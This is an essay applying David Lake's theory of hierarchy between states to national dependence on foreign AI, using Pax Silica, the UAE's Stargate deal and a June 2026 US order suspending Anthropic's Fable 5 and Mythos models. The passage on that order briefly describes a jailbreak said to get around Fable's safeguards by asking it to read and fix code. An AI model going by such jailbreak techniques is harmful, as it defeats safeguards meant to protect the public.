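# David Lake's theory of hierarchy between states and dependence on foreign AI

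## Lake's theory of authority between states

David Lake's theory of international hierarchy is an account of how some legally sovereign states come to hold authority over others. Lake, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, has developed it since the 1990s, and its main statement is the book *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). In his account, states strike a bargain in which a powerful state supplies security and order, and a weaker state gives up some of its freedom to decide for itself and accepts the powerful state's right to tell it what to do. Lake's evidence comes from US relations with other countries between 1950 and 2000, well before the question arose of whether a country that relies on foreign AI has made this kind of bargain or has only given its supplier a way to pressure it.

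### Authority without a world government

Scholars of international relations usually start from the premise that the international system is anarchic, meaning that no authority exists above states, not that the system is disorderly. Most then treat every relation between two states as anarchic too. Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, accepts the premise but rejects this inference as a fallacy of division, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of a whole is true of each part. For example, most firms have a boss even though the market they operate in does not.

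The disagreement is about what authority is. On the formal-legal view, authority is a right to command that an existing law or office confers. Lake's example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, a film actor who gained all the powers of the governor of California when he took office after an unusual but constitutional recall election. No law above states creates such an office for one of them, so the formal-legal view excludes authority between states by definition, regardless of how states behave.

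Lake thinks this view suits settled countries under the rule of law. For relations between states, he uses an older idea, relational authority, which is a right to command that grows out of an exchange. The idea comes from social contract theory and from anthropologists' work on how chiefs first gain power. The dominant state provides a social order, a term Lake takes from the theorist Hedley Bull, for whom it meant some security against violence, property free from constant challenge, and an expectation that people will keep their agreements. Providing order takes substantial resources, so the dominant state makes demands, for instance that the other state host its bases or refuse alliances with its rivals. The subordinate state complies as long as the order is worth more to it than the freedom it gives up.

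This trade becomes authority when the subordinate regards the demands as rightful and itself as bound to meet them, which gives the dominant state a right to punish refusal. That right depends on acceptance by enough of the ruled that the ruler can act against the rest, not on the agreement of any single subject. Within a subordinate state, the ruled are the citizens collectively. Across a region, they include the other subordinate states. When Cuba rejected American leadership, the Organization of American States voted in 1964 for mandatory trade sanctions against it. In Lake's reading, the other subordinates thereby legitimized the punishment of a state that had stopped recognizing American authority. The dominant state also has obligations. If it stops providing order, the subordinates withdraw their recognition and its authority lapses.

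### Degrees of hierarchy and how Lake measures them

Lake defines hierarchy as one state's authority over another. The more of the subordinate state's actions the dominant state may legitimately regulate, the greater the hierarchy. A subordinate might accept an order not to ally with a rival power but reject an order to join a war. The hierarchy would grow if it later accepted both.

Lake divides hierarchy between states into security and economic dimensions. Security hierarchy is authority over a state's defence and foreign policy, and ranges from ordinary diplomacy, through spheres of influence, to the protectorate. Economic hierarchy is authority over monetary and trade policy, and ranges from market exchange to dependency. An empire ranks high on both dimensions. Because nobody records authority directly, Lake infers it from two indicators for each dimension, all of which concern only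 US authority over other states.

| Indicator | How Lake calculates it | Highest in 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Troops (security) | US military personnel in the country ÷ the country's population | Panama |
| Independent alliances (security) | 1 ÷ number of the country's allies that are not also US allies, with the country counted as its own ally | Nearly all of the Americas and Western Europe |
| Exchange-rate regime (economic) | Four steps: floating; crawling peg to the dollar; fixed to the dollar; merged with the dollar | 11 countries, mostly in the Caribbean and Central America |
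| Relative trade dependence (economic) | Trade with the US ÷ GDP, minus the same ratios for Britain, China, France and Russia; negative results become zero | Canada |

Under the alliance formula, a country whose allies are all American allies too has only itself in the denominator, so it scores 1. If it has three allies that the United States does not share, it scores 1/4. A country with no American alliance scores zero. Lake admits that this gives odd results for Israel, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which are scored as if they were outside the American security order because they had no formal alliance treaty with the United States.

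Lake divides each indicator by its highest value in 1995, adds the two indicators on each scale, and divides the sum so that the highest-scoring country in 1995 gets exactly 1. That country was Panama in security and Canada in economics. The scaling makes years comparable but doesn't cap scores at 1, and some countries in other years score above 2. It also makes the security index sensitive to small differences in alliances. Panama had the top troop score, and if it also had the top alliance score, which almost every country in the Americas had, then a country with no American troops and only shared allies scores 0.5, and a single unshared ally cuts that to 0.25.

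Each indicator needs a further argument to show that influence amounts to authority. The argument for troops is fairly good. American soldiers near the border with North Korea would have drawn the United States into any war the North began, and they also restrained the South from provoking one. A government that builds such forces into its own defence plans has plausibly accepted the control that comes with them. The argument for trade is weaker. Lake reasons that a government which fails over many years to diversify its trading partners has tacitly accepted the influence of the main one. That may be so, but Canada has a long border with the largest economy in the world, and its trade would look much the same even if Canadians thought American influence wholly illegitimate.

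### Four predictions and the evidence for them

Lake predicts four effects if subordinate states trade sovereignty for order. They should spend less of their GDP on defence than other states, because the dominant state protects them. They should be more open to trade, especially with other subordinates of the same dominant state, because their common protector enforces common rules and helps settle disputes. The dominant state should come to their aid in a crisis more often than it aids other states, but not every time, because an unconditional promise would tempt them to act recklessly. They should also tend to follow the dominant state into war. Nearly all of Latin America followed the United States into both world wars, mostly with few troops or none, which Lake interprets as a show of respect for authority by countries with little of their own at stake.

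Lake reports support for all four, and the *Data* page for the 2009 book lists separate datasets of country-years, crises, pairs of states and wartime coalitions. He published the defence result first, in *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007), where he found that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less on defence relative to GDP and concluded that "subordination pays".

Lake published his data, so other researchers can check this. Miles Williams did so in *Rules and Enforcement*, a chapter of online notes. Lake had used linear regression, which fits defence spending poorly because most countries spend a little, a few spend a great deal, and some report zero. Williams used a quasi-Poisson model, which handles such skewed data and estimates proportional changes. He controlled for national income per head, democracy, military capability, the number of other alliances,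 and whether the country was in a militarized dispute that year.

Williams's coefficient on security hierarchy is −1.46, with a standard error of 0.50. A rise of 0.1 in the index is therefore associated with a fall of about 14% in expected defence spending as a share of GDP (e^(−0.146) ≈ 0.86), with a 95% interval from about 5% to about 22%. The coefficient on economic hierarchy is 0.12, with a standard error of 0.24, which is indistinguishable from zero. Lake had found the same difference between the two kinds of hierarchy and offered two explanations: the economic index may be a poor measure, or economic subordination may not bring military protection. The second seems plausible. If it is right, authority in one field need not bring the benefits of authority in another, which matters for any attempt to extend the theory.

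The size of the security effect is still somewhat suspect, because it implies that a single treaty makes a large difference to defence spending. By the arithmetic above, a country without American troops that drops its one unshared ally rises 0.25 on the index, and the same coefficient then implies defence spending about 31% lower.

Williams also tested a different prediction, that a dominant state should keep its subordinates from starting fights. Security hierarchy again has a significant effect (−0.96 in a logit model) and economic hierarchy does not. A country at the bottom of the security index has up to an 8% chance of starting a militarized dispute in a given year. The chance falls below 1% at scores between 2 and 3, though few countries ever scored that high.

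This fits Lake's observation that the regions under most American authority, North America and Western Europe, have also been the most peaceful, while South Asia, the Middle East and southern Africa have had little American authority and little peace. Southeast Asia fits less well, because the regional association ASEAN grew into a working security organisation only after the United States had left Vietnam, and partly in opposition to outside influence.

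The regional pattern also reveals the weakest point in the statistics. In a footnote to *Regional hierarchy*, Lake concedes that the hierarchy coefficients typically lose their significance once the models include a separate term for each region. He attributes this to hierarchy clustering by region, not to a lack of robustness. On his account, protecting one country also protects its neighbours, bases built for one can serve several, and subordinates reinforce each other's acceptance of the ruler, so a regional term absorbs the effect under study. He may be right, but Western Europe differs from South Asia in many ways besides its ties to Washington, and the figures cannot show which of the differences keeps defence budgets down. Williams's models contain no regional terms, so the re-analysis does not resolve the problem.

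### Consent or coercion

Even if the correlations are sound, they might not be evidence of authority. A country that foreign troops have occupied and disarmed will also spend little on defence, follow its occupier's foreign policy and avoid starting wars.

In the conference paper *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, Alexander Lanoszka (2011) argues that Lake's account belongs with the benign views of great-power leadership, in which both sides enter the contract because both gain. But when one state is far stronger, an observer can hardly tell whether the weaker one agreed or had no alternative. Lake assumes, without testing it, that states entered these relationships voluntarily. Even where both sides do gain, self-interest may be enough to explain compliance. Legitimacy, which is supposed to turn a trade into authority, would then not be needed to explain it.

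Lake answered some of these criticisms in a 2008 exchange with the political scientist Paul MacDonald. He pointed out that conquest and violence created most of today's nation-states, which later won acceptance from the people they ruled. A violent origin therefore does not settle whether authority exists now. Using force to discipline one member of an order does not settle it either, if the other members regard the order as rightful. In his 2009 book, Lake also allows that the theory may not fit the Soviet Union and its satellites in Eastern Europe.

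Those replies are reasonable up to a point, but Lake's index cannot show whether people accepted American power as legitimate, even in Panama, which ranked highest in security hierarchy in 1995. Six years earlier, American forces operating from their bases in Panama had overthrown and seized its ruler, Manuel Noriega. Perhaps most Panamanians welcomed this and regarded American power as legitimate, but a count of soldiers per head would give the same score to an invited garrison and a resented one.

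Lanoszka would ask whether one state dominates another, a concept from the philosopher Philip Pettit, instead of trying to weigh consent against coercion. A slave with a kindly master may go for years without interference but is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and need not consider the slave's interests. Interference without domination is more like a power of attorney, which the weaker party grants for its own purposes and can revoke. Moscow dominated its satellites by this test, since their leaders could not survive politically without its favour. Washington also put pressure on Western Europe in the early Cold War, but largely in ways that the Europeans wanted. The test has the advantage of replacing a question about attitudes with one about what would happen if the subordinate refused. Lake's theory applies more narrowly under this test, as a good description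 of some American alliances and a doubtful one of others.

In *Embedded authority*, MacDonald (2017) agrees with Lake that hierarchy is a relation of authority and not just inequality, but doubts that anything much like a contract produces it. MacDonald gives a larger role to informal practice and subtle manipulation. The dominant state is well placed in a network of ties, often as a broker between parties that have no direct link to each other, and it exercises authority through local intermediaries with whom it has to share some of it. MacDonald also notes that Lake admitted in earlier work that hierarchies based on voluntary negotiation may be almost too burdensome for the dominant state to sustain, and that technologically superior powers use coercion where negotiation falls short. If MacDonald is right, researchers should study who the intermediaries are and what they get, which a model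 of two states bargaining leaves out.

### Indirect rule

In his later book *Indirect Rule* (2024), Lake adds intermediaries to his theory. He argues that the United States has mostly controlled other countries through local groups whose goals were already close to its own. Such a group adopts the policies the dominant state prefers, and the dominant state helps it gain or keep power.

In *How to Run an Empire*, a set of slides on the theory, Lake (2020) presents the reasoning as a small formal model. Policy is a point on a line from 0 to 1. The domestic opposition wants 0, the dominant state wants 1, and the allied group wants something in between. On its own, the allied group achieves a policy of λπ, where π is its effort to influence policy and λ is the competence of its leader. Support worth γ from the dominant state shifts policy by λγ, to λ(π + γ), so an incompetent leader wastes much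 of the support. Part of γ pays for suppressing the opposition, and the rest is a side payment that induces the group to move policy further toward 1 than it would like.

Instead of ruling indirectly, the dominant state can leave the country alone or use force. Leaving it alone makes sense when the allied group is strong, capable and like-minded enough to deliver most of what the dominant state wants without help. Force becomes more attractive as victory becomes more likely and the expected losses from fighting shrink. Indirect rule is most likely when supporting the allied group takes few resources and the dominant state has large specific assets at risk, meaning investments that would lose much of their value if the relationship broke down.

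Lake classes both Adolfo Díaz's Nicaragua and Konrad Adenauer's West Germany as cases of indirect rule. Díaz, president in the 1910s and again in the 1920s, represented a narrow group that the United States kept in office. Adenauer, chancellor from 1949 to 1963, had broad support at home for policies that Washington also favoured. When the allied group is small, the regime has to be autocratic and the hierarchy is illegitimate. When it is large, the arrangement is compatible with democracy and looks voluntary from outside. Lake provisionally codes the Middle East since 1990 as a case in which the allies' aims are far from Washington's and the costs of keeping them in power are high.

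This changes the theory more than it may seem to. In Lake's 2009 account, hierarchy meant legitimate command, and the citizens of the subordinate state, as a body, conferred the legitimacy. An illegitimate hierarchy was almost a contradiction in terms. In the later account, a faction makes a bargain that leaves its opponents worse off, so whether the dominant state holds relational authority depends on how much of the country the faction represents. This partly answers Lanoszka, because the theory now asks who within a state consented rather than whether the state did. It also explains facts that the earlier theory did not. Benjamin Fordham, reviewing the book, credits it with linking anti-American feeling in formally allied countries to the United States' half-hearted record of promoting democracy. On this account, support for one side makes the other side worse off and hostile, and free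 elections might bring the hostile side to power. Fordham adds that the allied faction can draw its patron into unwanted conflicts, and that the case studies suggest mechanisms besides indirect rule.

The most substantial assessment so far, by Zürn (2025) in *Forms of Hierarchy in International Relations*, is very favourable. Zürn ranks *Indirect Rule* among the five most significant theoretical contributions to the field in two decades, and finds it convincing that post-1945 international institutions expressed inequality and dominance rather than a contract among equals. Zürn's reservation is that the model takes each group's preferences as given, which plays down their history and may hide long-standing inequalities in who gets what. In West Germany, for example, the governing parties wanted much of what Washington wanted. The model counts that as alignment, but those parties took shape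 while American troops occupied the country.

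## The case that dependence on foreign AI is a bargain

Lake developed his theory to explain armies, alliances, currencies and trade. The following list of what each side would have to supply for his exchange to hold for AI is therefore an inference from his account.

The supplying state would owe the dependent state reliable access to frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and the chips that run them, as well as help against attackers who use AI. In return, the dependent state would follow the supplier's export rules (for instance, not passing chips on to third countries), meet security conditions at its data centres, and limit its dealings with the supplier's rivals.

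Selling a state access to AI would count as supplying order in Lake's sense only if the dependent state had good reason to think its access would survive a shortage or a quarrel. American companies sell the models and chips, but the US government decides which countries may receive restricted exports, so any authority would belong to Washington. The dependent state would also have to regard Washington's conditions as rightful, not merely put up with them to get the chips.

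### Why most states need a supplier

A state will give up some of its freedom only for a large gain. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI strategy for middle powers, argues that the gain from foreign AI is large because these states need the best AI and cannot build it.

Competition creates the need for frontier AI. Firms with weaker AI may lose business to foreign rivals with better systems. Governments will have to process a flood of AI-assisted filings, legal challenges and synthetic media. Attackers will get close to the frontier through stolen models, jailbreaks and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so defenders will need systems at least as good. This last point is the closest to Lake's theory, in which dominant states supply security above all. Access to a frontier model is itself a form of protection if a country needs the model to defend its power grid.

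Most countries would struggle to build such models at home. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States, 15% in China and 10% everywhere else. Only 32 countries have any data centres built specifically for AI. Leicht adds that the most ambitious projects elsewhere promise only to match the capacity America had a year earlier. National developers such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada can build models that trail the frontier. But a government that expects them to reach it may take years to admit the mistake, and may meanwhile push its own firms toward inferior tools.

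Leicht also thinks the easy ways of importing AI are too fragile. Open-weight models are usually a generation behind, and their foreign makers may stop releasing them. Ordinary subscriptions leave the terms to young companies that keep changing their prices and products. Leicht prefers "compute for access", a government-backed agreement based on data centres, in which the developer guarantees certain capabilities to the importing country's government and sets terms for that country's private firms. The closest attempt so far, the Tech Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, has stalled.

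Leicht co-wrote a report for the Foundation for American Innovation on how Washington could promote AI exports to its allies, and so favours this trade from the seller's side too. The argument that most states cannot build frontier AI is still strong. It is less certain that they need the best model for most purposes, and Leicht claims only decent odds that they will need it for some. The argument is also better evidence that these states gain from the trade than that they consent to it, because a state that needs something only two countries can supply may accept terms it dislikes.

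### The United Arab Emirates and Stargate

The United Arab Emirates comes closest to the exchange described above. It was the first international partner in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. According to Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, the country used its capital, energy and geopolitical position to bargain, and gave up its goal of full technological independence in exchange for large infrastructure investment, a place in the American data-centre network and access to advanced models.

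The conditions came with the UAE–US AI Acceleration Partnership, a related agreement between the two governments. According to Song and colleagues, the agreement gives the Emirates secure access to American frontier compute, and the Emirates accept export controls and limits on collaboration with China. The limits on collaboration match Lake's theory most closely, since they resemble a ban on alliances with a rival.

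These terms contain no promise of help against attack, but Washington seems to regard the partnership as part of a wider relationship. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, praised the Emirates' courage in a trying time and said that "current events" made the partnership's work more meaningful (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). Such goodwill from a senior official has some value but falls well short of a guarantee.

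Chatham House concludes that the UAE is "a valued partner, not a vassal state", because it negotiated from strength and its investments help the United States keep its global dominance. This contrast is less sharp in Lake's theory, where subordinate states are valued partners too. A country that lets another limit its dealings with a third fits his description of a subordinate state quite well, as long as it thinks the other has a right to do so. The agreement's terms don't show whether the UAE thinks this. It may accept the limits on its dealings with China only to get chips, in which case the agreement is an unusual commercial contract.

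The UAE is also an unusual buyer, since few countries have so much capital and energy to offer. Chatham House concedes that a country that aligns with one superpower is betting that the superpower will remain willing and able to provide access. If the superpower's priorities change, the junior partner has few options. It may have to adopt foreign standards and values that its own people dislike, and it loses access to the rival bloc's technology and markets. The institute therefore recommends "informed dependence": enough domestic expertise to evaluate foreign systems, a way out, and written terms that include the conditions for suspension. A real way out would bring the arrangement closer to the revocable power of attorney that Lanoszka contrasts with domination.

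### Exporting the full stack

The United States used to put more weight on rationing AI chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and put India in the second, where buyers needed a licence for advanced chips. Washington rescinded the rule that May and now promotes exports of the whole American "stack", the layers of technology an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications. A Carnegie Endowment analysis of India's options (2026) describes a State Department initiative called Pax Silica as the front end of this effort and as a means of containing Chinese technology. The policy amounts to a bargain, because a country that takes the full American stack gets better access than under the old rule and has less reason to buy from China.

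Pax Silica began in December 2025, when the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration. Qatar and the UAE joined next, followed by India in February 2026. The European Commission signed for the EU in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories as of August.

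The *Pax Silica Declaration* says its signers want to build "an economic security order based on trust", which is very close to Lake's vocabulary, but their commitments are much looser than that phrase suggests. On supply, they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack", but they do not define a trusted partner, specify any quantity of chips or promise to help a partner under attack. On compliance, they "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their respective policies to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure, and they intend to tighten security checks on investment. The text sets no penalty for a signer that does neither.

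Two later texts extend the initiative. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), they commit to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. The statement matters more for hierarchy than its vague wording suggests, because it reaches beyond exports to how countries govern AI at home. A signature from a government that already disliked regulation shows only agreement, but it would be evidence of authority if a signer later dropped a planned regulation because it thought Washington had a right to ask.

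On 15 November 2026, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration: the seven founders, India, Qatar and the UAE. They agreed on what needs protection, including software, materials, components and know-how whose improper transfer could create military, economic or intelligence risks. They also proposed five working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The declaration is a form of political cooperation that creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations, and any specific measures depend on later decisions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

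The lack of binding law is not a serious objection for Lake, because relational authority does not require it. The lack of visible evidence that the United States is supplying order is a bigger problem, since he expects a dominant state to spend heavily on it. In March 2026 the State Department announced that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund, and in August it invited bids for a cargo-verification system, starting in Panama, worth up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from the records it examined how much of the fund Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The public listing for the cargo project gave its estimated total funding as $0. Private companies may supply much more than the government does, but they invest for profit and may move their investment if they can earn more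 elsewhere.

IANS's *AI security* (2026) reports that Helberg describes the initiative as "a two-way street", and Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) reports him saying that its members reject "weaponised dependency". American practice has not always matched these statements. Washington asked its partners to coordinate export controls while allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China for a 25% fee. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by CEPA, another Washington think tank, sums this up as "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington". Partners may still comply with such rules for the sake of access, but they have less reason to regard them as rightful.

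A government's signature is also weak evidence that its citizens accept the terms, which Lake's theory requires them to do. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The protesters may not represent most Filipinos, but if most do oppose the hub, the arrangement looks more like the illegitimate kind of indirect rule that Lake describes in his later book.

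### Accepting dependence and managing it

Other defenders of the bargain start from what sovereignty means. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, defines AI sovereignty as a range of strategies that improve a country's capacity to decide for itself about critical AI infrastructure and its use. The report rejects self-sufficiency as a goal because control of the AI stack is too scattered. A country would need minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models, applications and skilled people, and a few suppliers dominate several of these. Even the United States does not lead in physical inputs such as minerals and energy, though the report ranks it first in every other layer.

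They propose "managed interdependence" instead. A government would list its foreign dependencies layer by layer and work first on those it can realistically reduce. It would then spread its purchases among suppliers and partners, and use technical standards and procurement rules to keep its data and applications movable between providers. They concede that the fears behind AI sovereignty are often legitimate. Export controls have shown that a supplier can cut countries off from essential technology, foreign law may compel a provider to hand over data, and a military that analyses its data on a foreign cloud risks leaking intelligence. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both institutions, which say that donations did not influence the findings.

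Song and colleagues define sovereignty as agency and choice. They say a government wants control over its systems, access to frontier capability, and coherence among its regulatory, industrial, fiscal and diplomatic policies, but cannot maximise all three. They argue that refusing foreign AI can reduce a country's sovereignty, because a state that cannot use the best systems will come to depend on states that can. They also concede that today's choices may lock governments into systems that are too expensive or politically painful to replace, and that critical services such as health care and national security need a domestic fallback.

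That concession is a problem for their definition. A government may choose freely among several suppliers when it signs a contract and have almost no choice five years later, once its hospitals and tax offices run on one company's models. If sovereignty is choice, how hard it is to switch later is a better measure of it than the number of bidders at the start.

Leicht is more specific about what could go wrong, and matches each danger to a remedy:

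- **Overcharging.** A supplier raises prices or withholds its best model. Contracts and software that let the buyer change vendors should be enough to deal with this.
- **Throttling.** A supplier diverts scarce compute to its own training runs or domestic customers. Buyers cannot stockpile AI as they stockpile oil, and a supplier can always pretend that a shortage is real. Providers in several countries and more compute at home reduce the danger, at considerable cost.
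- **Cutoff.** A supplier turns off access altogether. Leicht admits that no affordable policy removes this risk. A country can run its most sensitive applications in secure domestic data centres, and allies can keep a weaker developer such as Mistral alive as a shared reserve.

Leicht regards a complete cutoff as a last resort because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The prospect of this damage is the main reason to expect a supplier to keep its side of the bargain. It is a much weaker deterrent to throttling, which a supplier can disguise and later reverse.

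A country that fully followed the advice to diversify would score lower on an AI version of Lake's trade-dependence index, so managed interdependence is partly a way to keep the benefits of the exchange while limiting the authority that comes with it. Diversifying to that degree is hard when the United States hosts most of the world's AI compute. A government that switches from one American company to another protects itself against a price rise but is still subject to the same American export rules.

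## The case that dependence on foreign AI is leverage

In June 2026 the US government applied its export rules to its allies, ordering an American company to withhold two AI models from all foreign nationals. Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. People who regard AI dependence as leverage think this episode is better evidence of the relationship than any declaration of partnership. In their view, a supplier has power because it can watch its customers and cut them off, whether or not they think it has the right to.

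### Surveillance and denial of access

Many of these writers draw on weaponized interdependence, a theory that the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman published in 2019. They observed that globalization had concentrated cross-border business in a few hubs, such as SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment messages. A state that controls a hub can monitor its traffic to learn about its users, which they call the panopticon effect. It can also shut chosen users out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

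*The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) finds both effects in compute. According to figures from 2024, Nvidia had about 88% of the market for the processors that run AI, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made over 90% of the most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had more than 60% of the cloud market. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) extends the theory to frontier models, where the hub is a few products and the cloud services that deliver them.

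Neither effect depends on the weaker side's consent. In Lake's theory, the dominant state issues commands, and the subordinate obeys at least partly because it thinks it should. Cutting off a state's access to a model gives it no command to obey, and surveillance works best on a target that doesn't know about it. A threat of cutoff can also produce obedience, which may look from outside just like the compliance Lake describes, but a state that obeyed only out of fear will stop once the threat has gone.

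American control of the hubs is incomplete. The machines that print the most advanced chips come from one Dutch company, ASML. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that France held up the EU's entry into Pax Silica until it had informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American chip export controls, such as those on ASML's equipment. Europe therefore has some leverage too, though a halt to new machines would take much longer to cause harm than the loss of a hosted model.

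### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was built on Mythos, a model highly capable of finding and exploiting software flaws, and had safeguards to stop users from using that capability. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5 itself.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the directive at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. A shared cloud service cannot easily sort its users by nationality, so Anthropic switched both models off that night for all users, including Americans. Its other models kept running. The economists García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) write in *Programmable Sovereignty* that Anthropic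 had ninety minutes' notice, but Anthropic's statement mentions no deadline.

The directive was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use the models and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy that Bloomberg saw. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

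The letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said that the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that rival models could do the same. Some officials apparently came to agree. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that they later considered the document behind the alarm misleading. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required (S&P Global (2026)).

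The order may have had other motives. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models. Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as further punishment.

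The legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds for the letter, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. That rule covers only a few countries, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. Commerce had also issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill before Congress would have given Commerce the power it assumed it had when it sent the letter.

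Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees only a model's answers, never its weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival can train a copy on enough of those answers (distillation). But Commerce's rules let companies release compiled programs to foreign nationals in the United States, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

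The order took effect within hours, even though its formal-legal authority at home was doubtful and there is little sign that it had relational authority abroad.

Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop mid-task. These businesses usually had no contractual remedy, because the withdrawal was a legal requirement rather than a failure by the provider. The Next Web (2026) reports that European governments, companies and research institutions with early access to Mythos lost that access without notice or a date for its return. This loss is more serious for Lake's theory than the commercial disruption, because the security argument for buying American AI is that defenders need the best models, and the supplier cut off its allies' defenders to keep the models from its enemies.

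Allied governments objected mainly to being treated like adversaries. The European Commission agreed that the models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi (2026)). At the G7 summit the following week, President Macron of France said it was good that Washington recognised the danger, but called the response "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI (Newsday (2026)). City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* quotes a source who told the Telegraph that Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment.

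The G7 leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Reiners writes that American controls on frontier models had only tightened by October. When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, his main request was for guarantees of future access, but the EU signed without getting any.

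On 26 June Washington let a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, says that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic and the American government settled these terms between them, and none of the terms protects a foreign government from another cutoff.

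Reiners thinks European fears of a "kill switch" are overblown. He sees the order as a hasty response to a security scare with the only tool available, and argues that a White House that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do it than closing the services of the country's most profitable companies. Reiners is probably right about the motive. The order was hardly an act of coercion, since Washington demanded nothing from any ally and cut off its own citizens too.

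The cutoff is still strong evidence of what Washington can do, and Pettit's account of domination turns on that ability. A cutoff that harmed allies by accident fits the account at least as well as one that harmed them on purpose.

### Access to data held abroad

There is less evidence of surveillance. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and has now promised to report malicious activity to the US government. Both measures have sensible security purposes, but they could also pass information about foreign users to Washington.

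The CLOUD Act of 2018 is a more general route. It requires companies under American jurisdiction to hand over data in their control when US authorities present a valid warrant or similar order, even if the servers are abroad. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened.

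The Act works through legal process in criminal cases, and companies can contest an order in court, so it does not permit unlimited spying. But an order does not require France's consent. A data centre near Paris offers little protection from an American warrant if an American company controls the data in it.

### Structural power, techno-hegemony and digital colonialism

A supplier may have power even if it never issues an order or reads a file. In the 1980s, the British scholar Susan Strange argued that students of world politics paid too much attention to relational power, her term for one state's ability to make another do something. (This has little to do with Lake's relational authority.) She thought structural power, the ability to set the framework within which others have to act, was deeper. It comes from control over security, production, finance or knowledge.

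Ereli proposes compute as a fifth such domain, or as the material base on which the other four increasingly depend. Intelligence agencies, factories, banks and researchers all use AI, so whoever controls compute increasingly sets the terms on which they work. This account differs from Lake's more than weaponized interdependence does. A government that plans its hospitals around the chips it expects to be able to buy has adapted to American power without receiving a command, so it has nothing to accept or reject as rightful.

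Ereli applies this to the Gulf, where the AI deals of May 2025 combined access to chips with security guarantees, investment commitments and political alignment. Lake would see these deals as an exchange. Ereli argues that a country that aligns itself with Washington gets compute now but becomes more dependent later. Both descriptions fit the deals, and differ only on whether the Gulf governments think Washington is entitled to ask for these terms.

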